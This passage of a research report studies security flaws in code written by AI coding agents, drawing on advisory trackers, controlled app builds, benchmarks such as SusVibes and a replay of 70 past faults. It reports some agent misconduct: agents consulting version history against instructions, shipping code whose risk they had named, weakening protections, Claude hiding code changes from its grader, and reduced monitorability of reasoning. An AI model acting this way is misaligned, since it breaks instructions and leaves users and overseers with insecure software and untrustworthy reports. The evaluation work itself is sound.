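3. It looks up which earlier commit introduced the faulty lines, using a standard tool that shows who last changed each line.
4. It checks that earlier commit for the marks of an AI tool.
5. An AI model studies the fix and then judges whether the marked commit caused the fault or merely touched the same file.

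The last step matters because agents edit many files without breaking them, and they also write fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same marks in the commits that advisories cite.

The method normally starts from lines that the fix changed or removed. A fix for a missing login check may only add lines, which leaves no faulty line to trace. The tracker's AI investigator can read the rest of the history and may still find the source, but the tracker is most likely to overlook missing checks, the most common kind of fault in the audit of 200 apps.

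Exposed Supabase databases will rarely appear in the tracker, which only includes vulnerabilities with an advisory and a public fix. The owner of a small app who fixes the exposure by turning on row-level security usually publishes neither. Even CVE-2025-48757, the entry for Lovable's apps, has no single fix to trace. The tracker therefore mainly covers open-source software that other people install.

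The lab's data start in May 2025, and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 cases for that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts for 2026 of 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports a total of 74 cases out of 43,849 advisories by 20 March. Georgia Tech rated 14 of the 74 critical and 25 high. A later version of the front page of the tracker, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, covers advisories up to 24 March and lists 78 cases, 43 of them critical or high.

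The lab publishes no total for login or authorization faults, though Georgia Tech names authentication bypass as one of the types found. Three of the ten recent cases on the front page are clearly faults of this kind. In MyTube, a stranger could become an administrator through the function for registering a passkey, a replacement for a password. The other two are in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. One check compared a list of permitted users with display names, which users can change. The other let everyone in when the list was empty. The ten cases are too few, and too dominated by one project, to give a percentage.

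### Why the count rose

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and, he says, relied heavily on vibe coding. The lab can confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers removed most traces of AI use.

Some cases must lack marks, so 74 is very probably too low. The multiplier is much less certain. If AI had caused all 300 of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, that project alone would raise the total from 74 to about 354, nearly five times the confirmed number. The lower end of the estimate could therefore come almost entirely from one project, and nobody has shown that other projects remove marks as thoroughly.

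OpenClaw also makes the monthly rise harder to interpret. It accounts for five of the ten recent entries on the front page, and its popularity rose sharply in January, when the counts began to climb. Some of the increase may be due only to many people looking for vulnerabilities in the same heavily vibe-coded program at once.

The amount of AI code also grew quickly. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one marked commit, the AI share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. That growth alone could eventually lead to about four times as many vulnerabilities, although they normally take time to find. Zhao told The Register that volume is only part of the reason, because people now publish whole projects they have barely read. That is plausible, but the counts don't show how much each factor contributed.

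Changes in the tracking may also have contributed. Between 20 and 24 March, the number of advisories scanned rose by almost 3,000, several times the usual pace, which suggests that the lab had added sources. The list of AI tools it can recognise also seems to have grown, since Georgia Tech SSLab gives "15+" on the project's code page and 40 on its method page. A rate would be more useful than a count. The lab could compare vulnerabilities per thousand commits for marked and unmarked code of the same age in the same projects.

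The small total doesn't show that agents write safe code either. Zhao argues that 74 cases are implausibly few when Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits, and he attributes the shortfall to agent-written commits that carry no identifying mark. The total is also low because only 24% of the advisories scanned had a fix, so the proper comparison is 78 cases out of about 11,200, or 0.7%. Another reason is that vulnerabilities published this spring were often in code written long before, when agents were rare. GitGuardian puts Claude Code's share of public commits at 0.4% for the whole of 2025. A rate of 0.7% is not obviously low compared with that, but the two figures cover such different software that they can't show that agents are worse than people.

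## Controlled tests in which agents build or extend apps

Incidents, scans and repository counts rarely show what the user asked the agent to do. In a controlled test, researchers write the request, give it to every agent, and decide beforehand what counts as a secure result. The task may be to build a whole app, add a feature to an existing project, or write only a few lines of code. Longer tasks reveal more about access control but take more work to score.

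### Building whole apps

In December 2025 Tenzai, a company with its own AI hacking agent, had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three web apps. The prompts specified the features and technologies but gave no security advice. Tenzai tested the 15 apps with conventional code scanners and AI agents that attacked them, and people verified every finding, according to a talk abstract from AppSec Day Israel (2026).

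SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* puts the total at 69 vulnerabilities, an average of 4.6 per app, while the later talk abstract gives 70. In *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, a Tenzai researcher told Holmes and McLaughlin that the company had wanted to find out which tool was best for security. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reports that the agents' totals were similar. Each agent built each app only once, so a small difference between agents could easily have been due to chance.

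None of the apps had an exploitable SQL injection flaw. The agents consistently used parameterized queries, which keep a visitor's input separate from the database command. The apps also had no exploitable cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. The agents often failed to clean the input, but they correctly used page-building frameworks that made it harmless. Xint likewise found few injection flaws in its new AI-built apps.

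The agents did much worse on authorization. They handled simple permissions reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, and they didn't enforce the rules everywhere, even though Tenzai says its prompts gave clear and detailed guidance on them. This differs from the most common failure in the audit, where nobody had asked for the missing protection.

The agents also left out basic checks on orders and prices. Four of the five built apps that accepted orders for negative quantities, and three allowed products with negative prices. All five let an outsider make the app's server send requests to any address, in a task that Tenzai had designed to invite this flaw. The apps almost never limited repeated login attempts or blocked other sites from triggering actions in a signed-in user's name. In most cases the agents hadn't tried to add these protections.

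In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked agents for an app with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, left the security choices open, and ran the same 33 attacks on each result. They tested each combination of agent and starting project three times to account for chance. They concluded that the scores mostly reflected the web framework. If so, some of what looks like an agent's judgment comes from the framework's defaults. The security company DryRun Security had three agents build apps and also found missing protections and faulty login logic, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*.

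*BaxBench* is a larger, more automated version of the same idea. Its 392 tasks each require a model to write the server side of an app from a description of what its endpoints should do. Automated tests check whether the result works, and expert-written attacks then check whether it is secure. On average, about half of the working solutions are insecure. The leaderboard has separate scores for prompts with different amounts of security advice. Adding security requirements makes the coding harder and leads to more solutions that don't work.

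### Rebuilding features that people once got wrong

SusVibes, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring), asks agents to add a feature to a real project, which, unlike a new app, has existing users and older code to protect. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, began with commits that had each fixed a security flaw in an open-source Python project. They went back to the version just before each fix and had an AI agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another AI agent then wrote a request to put the feature back, in the style of an ordinary GitHub issue with no mention of security. The agent being tested gets that request and the rest of the project, which averages 236,000 lines.

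The tests come from the project's own history. Functional tests, 67 per task on average, check whether the feature works. The security tests, usually only a few, are based on those that the developers added with the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if three versions of the project behaved as expected:

- With the feature deleted, the tests fail.
- With the old, flawed feature, the functional tests pass and the security tests fail.
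- With the repaired feature, both sets pass.

A solution counts as secure only if it also works, because an agent that wrote nothing would introduce no flaws. Five software engineers looked for security tests that might reject a safe solution just because it differed from the original fix. The researchers revised many tests and ended up with 186 tasks.

In one task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. Django stores a password as a hash, a scrambled value that takes a noticeable time to compute, so a normal check is slow. Some accounts have no usable password, perhaps because their owners sign in through another service. The agent's function correctly refused password logins to these accounts, but it did so immediately, while a login attempt with a username that doesn't exist takes longer. Anyone timing the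 replies could work out that a quickly refused username belongs to a real account, and then target its owner with phishing. The secure version runs a fake check before refusing, so all replies take about the same time. Both versions pass the functional tests because both give the right answer.

This leak is much subtler than a table of notes that anyone can read, and it affects only accounts for which the function returns early. An agent could miss it and still write a sound access rule. Another task, which is closer to everyday login faults, requires code that restores a user's session from a stored cookie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version recorded how long a session should last but never compared that limit with the session's age, so a cookie copied months earlier would still work.

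In the original results, SWE-agent, an open-source agent harness, running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. The task requests did not mention security, but Zhao and colleagues had added a general reminder to follow best security practices, so the lack of a mention alone does not explain the low score. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working and secure code to 15.1%, or six more tasks out of 186, but slightly lowered the share with working code.

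### Newer models on the same tasks

Those results are now out of date. Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, reruns the SusVibes tasks on commercial agents as new models appear. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that in September 2026 Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 produced code that worked for 87.2% of the tasks and code that both worked and was secure for 37.4%. For Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 82.1% and 34.1%, respectively.

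Endor Labs excludes copied fixes from these scores, whether a model found the original fix in the project's version history or remembered a published one from training. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had looked in the version history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) shows that Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if remembered fixes counted. With those fixes excluded, Opus 5 trails by 32.4% to 37.4%. Excluding them is the right choice for a test of judgment, but may be a little harsh, because a model that remembered a fix might also have worked it out.

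Small differences between the scores mean little. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1's secure score as 36.9%, which differs from 37.4% by one task. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* recommends allowing two to three points either way for variation between runs, so Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra may only reflect that variation.

The improvement over earlier models is much larger than that. Fable 5.0 had scored 19.6%, and the best result listed in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* by the end of May was 24.0%. The September results no longer fit Compagna's April judgment that agents were getting better at writing working code but not safe code. Part of the gain comes from more solutions working, but the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from about 30% for Fable 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol to about 42% for their successors.

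Haynes notes that the two new models scored within 1.4 points of each other on this measure and suggests that the figure may reflect the problem rather than any one model. That seems premature, since the figure had just risen by ten points or more. Flawed tests may also cause some of the remaining failures. Endor Labs still uses the older set of 200 tasks, though it excludes a few with overly strict tests from the score.

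Fable 5.1 also solved an access task that no other combination on the leaderboard had solved. Home Assistant, a home automation program, had an error log that could contain sensitive data, and the original code let anyone on the network read it without logging in. The agent read how the project handled logins, noticed that files served the usual way skip the login check, and wrote a version that requires a login. Nobody had told it that the log was private, but it could see how the rest of the project protected its pages, an example that an agent setting up the first table of a new app doesn't have.

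### Two other benchmarks built from real flaws

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives agents instructions that don't mention security. It makes three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. To catch security tests that only look for certain words, the researchers pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required that the code still fail the tests.

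The six agents, all running 2026 models, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best secure score, 25.1%, and the others scored 16.4% to 24.7%. The best model wrote working, secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. So an agent that avoids a flaw in one function may well introduce it when it writes the whole file.

Wu and colleagues also report that agents almost never guarded against weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy. This result bears most directly on data access, because "only the author may read this note" is such a policy. Missing an unstated rule is excusable when the owner's wishes are unclear, as with whether club members may see each other's phone numbers. That excuse is weaker for private messages or passport scans, where a competent programmer would assume privacy or ask. The agents couldn't ask, because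 the researchers had switched off their interactive tools.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes back to the moment when a developer first introduced a flaw and gives the agent the same job in the same version of the code. SusVibes instead removes a flawed feature shortly before its repair, which may be years after someone wrote it. The SecureVibeBench researchers traced faulty lines back to earlier commits, then ran a program to confirm that it triggered the flaw after the suspected commit but not before. This check and further filtering reduced 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities to 105 tasks.

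One study scored function by comparing the agent's version with the original developer's on the project's tests. To check security, it ran a program that triggers the memory error and used a code scanner to look for new problems, although about half of the scanner's warnings in a sample were false alarms. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 46.7% of the tasks correctly and 23.8% both correctly and securely. All the tasks involve memory errors in C and C++, so the results reflect how carefully agents code but not whether they correctly restrict who can read a database.

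| Tasks | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, original test | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, run by Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| SusVibes, run by Endor Labs, September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |

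None of these percentages measures the share of AI-written code that has a vulnerability. Compagna wrote in April that more than 80% of AI-generated code in realistic settings introduces vulnerabilities, but every SusVibes task was chosen because a human programmer once made a security mistake on it. Wu and colleagues went further and favoured the hardest of their public cases. Most everyday requests, such as changing the layout of a page, offer far less opportunity for a security mistake. The scores are useful for comparing models on hard cases, and they show that passing the functional tests is poor evidence of security.

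### Short pieces of code

Veracode, a security company, has tested more than 100 models on small programming tasks. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate is 56%, almost unchanged from 55% in its first report. GPT-5.5, the best of the newest models, passed 68%. The press often cites these figures, partly because Veracode repeats the same tests and can show a trend.

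The tests cover four programming languages and four kinds of vulnerability. Broken access control is not among them, so the scores don't measure how well a model judges who should see which data. Models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of those on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection, where an attacker inserts false entries into an app's records. Because these rates differ so much, the average depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

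Adding access control to such a test would be difficult. Suppose the task is to write a function that fetches a note by its number. The function may be safe if the database lets users read only their own notes, if the calling code has already checked the user's permission, or if the notes are public announcements. Otherwise, it lets any user read everyone's notes. A grader who sees only the function can't tell which case applies.

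Models failed most of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks, yet Tenzai found no exploitable case of this flaw in 15 complete apps. Different models and tasks may explain part of the gap, but Tenzai's explanation is that the frameworks protected code that would have looked unsafe by itself. For access control, testing a function by itself can easily understate the risk instead, because a sound check in one function doesn't help if another function returns the same data without one.

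### Developers with and without AI

None of the benchmarks compares agents with people fairly. SecureVibeBench comes closest because it gives agents the original developers' tasks, but all 105 tasks were chosen because the original developer introduced a security flaw. An agent that avoids the flaw half the time therefore isn't necessarily better than programmers in general. A fair test would give the same tasks to other programmers.

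User studies include new programmers, though they mostly test people who use an assistant rather than agents working alone. Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which describes that result, reports on observations of and interviews with 15 professional engineers. It found that assistants left out security constraints unless someone asked for them. The study had no comparison group, so it describes habits without measuring the effect of using an assistant.

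Newer trials have not reproduced the 2023 result. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelance site Upwork and gave them the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. Code security did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. With 159 people split into three groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives no support to the idea that AI makes a programmer's code much less secure.

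*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers solve security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them produce working code, especially on the harder tasks. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution with or without it, so that measure can't show which condition is safer. The participants knew the researchers would assess security, yet only a few raised it when working with Copilot.

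All of these participants could program, unlike the typical customer of an app builder. The finding on experience suggests that this difference matters, but it comes from professional programmers and may not extend to people who write no code. A more useful comparison for app builders would have an agent working for a novice and a hired programmer build the same app, then run the same hidden tests on both versions.

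### Settings outside the code

The large benchmarks run each solution in an isolated container. This makes the scores repeatable but leaves out parts of the environment where many of the published faults arose: the Supabase dashboard with its own defaults, the choice between a public and a secret key, and the button that publishes the app to everyone. An agent could score well on SusVibes and still create a table by command with row-level security off. Tenzai's test is closer to what app builders do, but its prompts specified the technologies, so the agents didn't have to decide whether users should reach the database directly.

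Researchers could test for these faults better by giving each agent an empty hosted backend, asking for the private notes app, and letting the agent publish it. They would then check access as Supabase recommends, both signed out and as a user who doesn't own the notes. Next, they could tell the agent that the notes page is empty and see whether it repairs the owner rule or removes it. This second request matters because many of the faults in the audit of 200 apps appeared when an agent later extended or repaired something, and most current tests make only one request.

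Even this test would record only whether the data was safe at the end, not whether the agent had considered the owner rule. Deng and colleagues tried to examine that kind of question in their replay experiment.

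## Whether agents miss the risk or see it and ship anyway

Suppose an agent builds the private notes app and leaves row-level security off. The agent may not know that a table in a hosted backend needs access rules. It may know this and explain it well when asked, but fail to apply it to the table it is creating. It may notice the problem but postpone the fix because the page works and the user wants a demo. Or the user may have told it to turn row-level security off so that the notes would appear. A scan or an audit finds the same open table in all four cases.

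"Know" and "see" are shorthand here for what an agent writes and does, since nobody can observe its judgment directly. In those terms, the four explanations predict different things:

| Why the result is insecure | If someone asks the agent about the rule | If the request includes a general reminder to be careful | In the record of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the rule | Wrong answer | Little change | No mention of the risk |
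| It doesn't notice that the rule applies | Right answer | Fewer faults | No mention of the risk |
| It ranks the rule below a working demo | Right answer | Fewer faults | Names the risk and moves on |
| It obeys an unsafe instruction | Right answer | Depends on which instruction wins | Cites the instruction |

It is hardest to tell whether an agent missed a risk or noticed it but ranked it low, because a reminder should help in both cases. The remaining evidence is the trace, a record of the agent's messages, commands and whatever reasoning the developer makes visible. If the trace mentions the risk, that is good evidence that the agent noticed it, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that the agent missed it, since an agent may not write down everything that affects its choices.

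### Models mostly know the rules

The easiest explanation to test is that agents don't know enough about secure coding. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned 456 published secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule states, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, and whether it matters in a given situation. The four models they tested averaged between 86% and 97% correct on each set of rules.

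The same models did much worse when they had to write code. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the strongest of the four, produced code that both worked and withstood attack on 60.5% of small programming tasks and 34.2% of the web apps in BaxBench. Patir and colleagues found an average gap between knowledge and secure working code of 48 points for the small tasks and 73 points for the web apps, across all the models and methods.

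Those gaps exaggerate the security problem, because much of the code didn't run. Only 52.6% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's web apps worked, and 65% of the working ones were secure. That leaves a gap of perhaps 20 to 30 points between the 65% and the model's knowledge score. The questions also give the model a hint, because even a question about whether a rule applies has to mention the rule. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model would think of the rule unprompted.

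Still, a lack of security knowledge doesn't seem to explain the failures in general. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's secure score on the small tasks rose from 60.5% to 91.6% when it worked inside the Codex agent, with access to files and a command line. The agent software gave it a better way to build and run code but no new security rules. The models tested are also older and smaller than the ones people now use to build apps, and newer models presumably know at least as much about security.

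An agent can also notice a rule, try to follow it and get it wrong, which fits none of the four explanations. In one of the tasks, a model had to stop attackers from inserting line breaks into part of a web response. It checked that the text used a valid character encoding, but line breaks are valid characters, so the attack still worked. Such failures probably matter on hard tasks. Zhao and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that current prompting methods don't adequately fix the problem, which would be surprising if agents only needed a reminder to notice it. Failed attempts should be less common with login checks, which are usually easy to write once someone thinks of them.

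### Replaying 70 old faults

The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from a replay experiment that Deng and colleagues ran after auditing 200 apps. They took faults that agents had introduced in real projects, returned each project to its earlier state, and asked an agent to do the same job again.

The researchers could only use faults where the earlier state of the project was available, the original task was clear, and a reviewer could judge the outcome. They drew 70 of these at random, covering seven of the audit's eight failure modes. They left out faults caused by invented functions because these are hard to reproduce. For each fault, they either restored the previous commit or removed only the faulty code, then wrote a request for the same feature. Reviewers checked whether the same fault, or a similar one, came back.

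The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, with an ordinary agent harness and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other conditions each changed one thing. None of the requests revealed the fault that the reviewers would look for. The experiment ran each task three times under each condition, for a total of 1,680 runs, and the fault recurred in 434 of them.

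| Condition | Change from the baseline | Faulty runs out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Production-ready | The request asks for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Hardened harness | The harness includes a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Polished | The request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Self-check | The request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
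| Strongest model | GPT-5.6 Sol replaces Terra | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weakest model | GPT-5.6 Luna replaces Terra | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | The request includes technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The experiment used only tasks on which an agent had already introduced a fault, so the 25.7% isn't a general failure rate. But it did not count new faults, which may have been present in runs without the old one.

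With 210 runs, a rate near 26% has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way, after a rough correction for repeated attempts at the same task. The margin would be about 6 points if all the runs were independent, but the three attempts at one task are related, since an easy task tends to come out safe every time. If the three attempts always agreed, the 210 runs would provide no more information than 70, and the margin would be about 10 points. The correction is based on how often the attempts disagreed, which was in 123 of the 560 combinations of task and condition, or 22%.

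The reductions from the production-ready request (14.8 points) and the hardened harness (13.8 points), and the 20-point increase from the detailed technical prompt, are still larger than chance would easily produce. The weakest model's extra 13.8 points are closer to what chance could produce, though a real difference is likely. There were only four fewer faulty runs out of 210 with the self-check, and the strongest model had one more than the baseline, so neither result is evidence of an effect. However, Sol could be several points better or worse than Terra without the experiment showing it. All the conditions used the same 70 tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a more precise answer.

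### What changed when the request changed

The production-ready request is the most informative condition because it contains no security rule, so the agent can't have learned anything about passwords or permissions from it. It still cut the faults by more than half. For the hidden security rules, the audit's largest group of faults, the count fell from 16 of 66 runs to 4, so in most of those cases the agent must already have had the knowledge it needed. The hardened harness, which spelled out security practices, did no better overall.

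This doesn't settle whether the agent failed to notice the risk or ranked it low. The phrase "ready for production" might prompt an agent to look for risks it would otherwise miss, or it might correct a reasonable guess that a short, casual request calls for a quick demo. Faults from demo-oriented design also fell, from 13 of 42 runs to 5, which is consistent with both explanations but slightly favors the second.

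The experiment scored only whether the fault returned, so it is also unclear how many of the safer runs produced a working feature. When Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own answers on small tasks, the share of its working code that was secure rose from 71% to 96%, but the share of its code that worked fell from 85% to 60%. In one case the model switched to a stronger form of encryption that the rest of the program couldn't decrypt. A simple request for production-ready code is probably less disruptive, but the 11% can't be treated as a pure gain until someone tests the features.

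Competing goals show up most clearly in a different group of tasks, where the original agent had weakened a protection to make a feature work. The baseline agent did so again in 13 of 27 runs (48%), the highest rate of any failure mode, though this figure is rough because there were only nine such tasks. This cause was much less common in the audit than hidden rules, so the most common cause is not necessarily the one most likely to recur. Even under the best conditions, the fault remained in 7 of 27 runs.

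The detailed technical prompt made results worse in every group of tasks. After reading the traces, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgment. Some of the technical details may also have described a weak design, in which case the agent was partly obeying an unsafe instruction. Deng and colleagues hint at this when they advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. Testing equally detailed prompts that specify safe designs would show how much of the effect comes from detail alone.

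Different results from identical runs are further evidence that agents aren't simply ignorant of the risk. If an agent writes a permission check in one run and omits it in another, with the same model, project and request, it can't be entirely unaware of the rule. Some safe runs may be luck, such as when the agent happened to choose a design that avoided the problem. But half of the 70 faults recurred under at least three of the eight conditions, so some tasks tend to produce the same mistake however the request is worded.

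### Naming the risk and shipping it

Deng and colleagues also read the traces of all 434 faulty runs. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code. It often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

Those 90 runs are the best direct evidence that agents sometimes see a risk and ship anyway. They do not show how often agents ignore a risk they have seen, because that also depends on how often agents named the risk and dealt with it in the 1,246 runs where the fault did not return. If they did so in 300 of those runs, agents would have ignored the risk in 90 of 390 cases, or 23%. If they did so in only 30, the rate would be 90 of 120, or 75%. The actual rate could be measured from the same traces.

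The other 344 faulty runs contain no explicit acknowledgement of the risk, and in many of them the agent probably didn't notice it. *SecureVibe* (2026), which trains agents to code more securely, supports that reading. It compared the steps that agents took and found that the insecure agent was less likely to plan, write code or run tests for security requirements that nobody had stated. Training on explicit planning and testing tasks helped more than adding examples of secure work, and the improvement carried over to types of weakness absent from the training. This would make sense if the agent had lacked the habit of looking for unstated requirements more than knowledge of particular rules.

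With newer models, it may become harder to tell whether an agent that doesn't mention a risk has missed it. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, monitorability (roughly, how much an observer can learn from a model's visible reasoning) has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A replay with these models would therefore need evidence beyond the traces to establish what the agent had noticed, though neither finding suggests that coding agents hide security faults on purpose.

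### Agents that copy a flaw and recognise it afterwards

In a newer experiment, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents about their own faulty code. For *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, they removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory error had once occurred, then asked five recent models to write the missing section. The task stayed the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it.

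On average across the models, the share of safe solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was unsafe than when it was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code in 91% of attempts with a good example nearby and in 42% with a bad one. A general security reminder raised those figures to 100% and 68% but did not stop the copying. An instruction to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between good and bad examples for all five models.

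The researchers then asked three of the agents two questions about their faulty solutions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific fault in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they referred to similar, equally flawed code in 76.5% of cases. Changing the example changed the result, which supports these explanations over the possibility that the agents made them up afterward.

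The 69.9% is evidence that the agents could recognise the fault when asked, but not that they had noticed it while writing, because a question about bugs is itself a strong hint. Sun and colleagues asked about bugs only in faulty solutions, so it is unclear how often an agent would have reported a bug in sound code. The agents rarely mentioned the danger in their final messages to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its faulty solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

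One comparison suggests that Opus 5.5 mostly hadn't noticed the risk. Anthropic (2026) gave its models records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the system grading it, and asked for a summary without asking about those changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time, and Opus 5.5 did so at about the same rate. A model that usually reports such awkward behavior would presumably also mention a security fault it had noticed. The two tests are quite different, though, and Opus 5.5 may have considered the pattern unremarkable because it already appeared throughout the project.

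The high recognition rate seems to conflict with the replay, where asking agents to review their changes barely helped. Timing may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues asked about bugs after the agent had finished, whereas the replay included the review in the original request, and an agent could satisfy that by checking that the feature worked. The kind of fault may matter too. A memory error can crash a program, so it is clearly a bug, but a function that returns every user's notes works as written, and an agent looking for bugs may see nothing wrong unless it checks who is allowed to call the function.

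It is uncertain how far the copying extends to data access. Sun and colleagues also had agents build web apps beside finished, unrelated apps. When the finished apps were flawed, the share of new apps that were working and secure fell by only 3.4 percentage points. When they were secure, it rose by 4.4. The effect could be larger within a single app, where a new function usually has to fit in with the existing ones. An agent that leaves the owner check out of its first few functions may well treat them as the pattern for the rest.

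### Stronger models and developers' own tests

If agents mostly know the rules, a more capable model won't necessarily be safer. The replay fits this only loosely, because Luna was clearly worse than Terra, although Terra and Sol were indistinguishable. GPT-6 Astra has since replaced these models at the top of OpenAI's range, and Compagna found that it did much better on the SusVibes tasks than Sol, which had scored 20.1% for working, secure code. Repeating the replay with Astra might therefore give a lower rate. But Sun and colleagues included Astra in their C and C++ tests, and its code was still less safe when the nearby example was unsafe.

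System cards discuss security at length, but they mostly cover models' ability to attack software. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 calls the family a meaningful advance in cybersecurity and reports that Sol and Terra can find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* lists gains over GPT-5.5, including a rise from 47.9% to 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws. Veracode points out that this doesn't measure how securely the model writes code. The cyber capability tests in Anthropic's card also concern finding and exploiting flaws, and Endor Labs made the same criticism of the tests that Anthropic highlighted when it launched Fable 5.

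Both critics sell code-security products, but the distinction is sound. An agent in an attack test has the task of finding a weakness, while an agent making a notes app has to consider security unprompted while working on a different request. Developers could measure this by giving a model ordinary building tasks that don't mention security and publishing how often it adds the necessary protection, only warns the user, or does neither.

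### "Users did not ask for security"

Agents can be defended, partly, on the grounds that they do what people ask, and people ask for a feature. Someone who wants a quick prototype may not want an agent to spend an hour on permissions, and in the replay, a few words about the intended use can more than halve the faults. Agents can also do harm by adding things nobody wanted, as when a model's better encryption broke the program.

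But even people who know about security leave it out of their requests. The engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* could name common vulnerabilities and describe good authorization practice, but they left all of this out of their first prompts and expected to catch problems in review. The study calls this the prompting gap and attributes it partly to tools that invite users to describe only functionality. If even experienced engineers don't ask for security, an agent can infer very little about what a user wants when that user has never heard of row-level security and doesn't mention it.

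Someone who asks for private notes with a login is also asking that other people not be able to read them, even if they don't name the database feature that prevents it. If it's still unclear what the user wants, a good agent would ask, or choose the restrictive setting and tell the user.

The defence is weakest for the 90 runs in which the agent named the risk itself, because it had already seen what the user had left out. A warning is better than silence, but it may not help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 147 of 201 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. For six of seven kinds of action, these developers approved an agent's proposals without close review more often than the others did. This makes it hard to assume that a warned user will step in. It doesn't show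 that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. A beginner using an app builder may not understand the warning at all.

Agents don't always keep strictly to the request, either. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. The same family left out protections in the replay, so reluctance to do anything extra can't fully explain the omissions.

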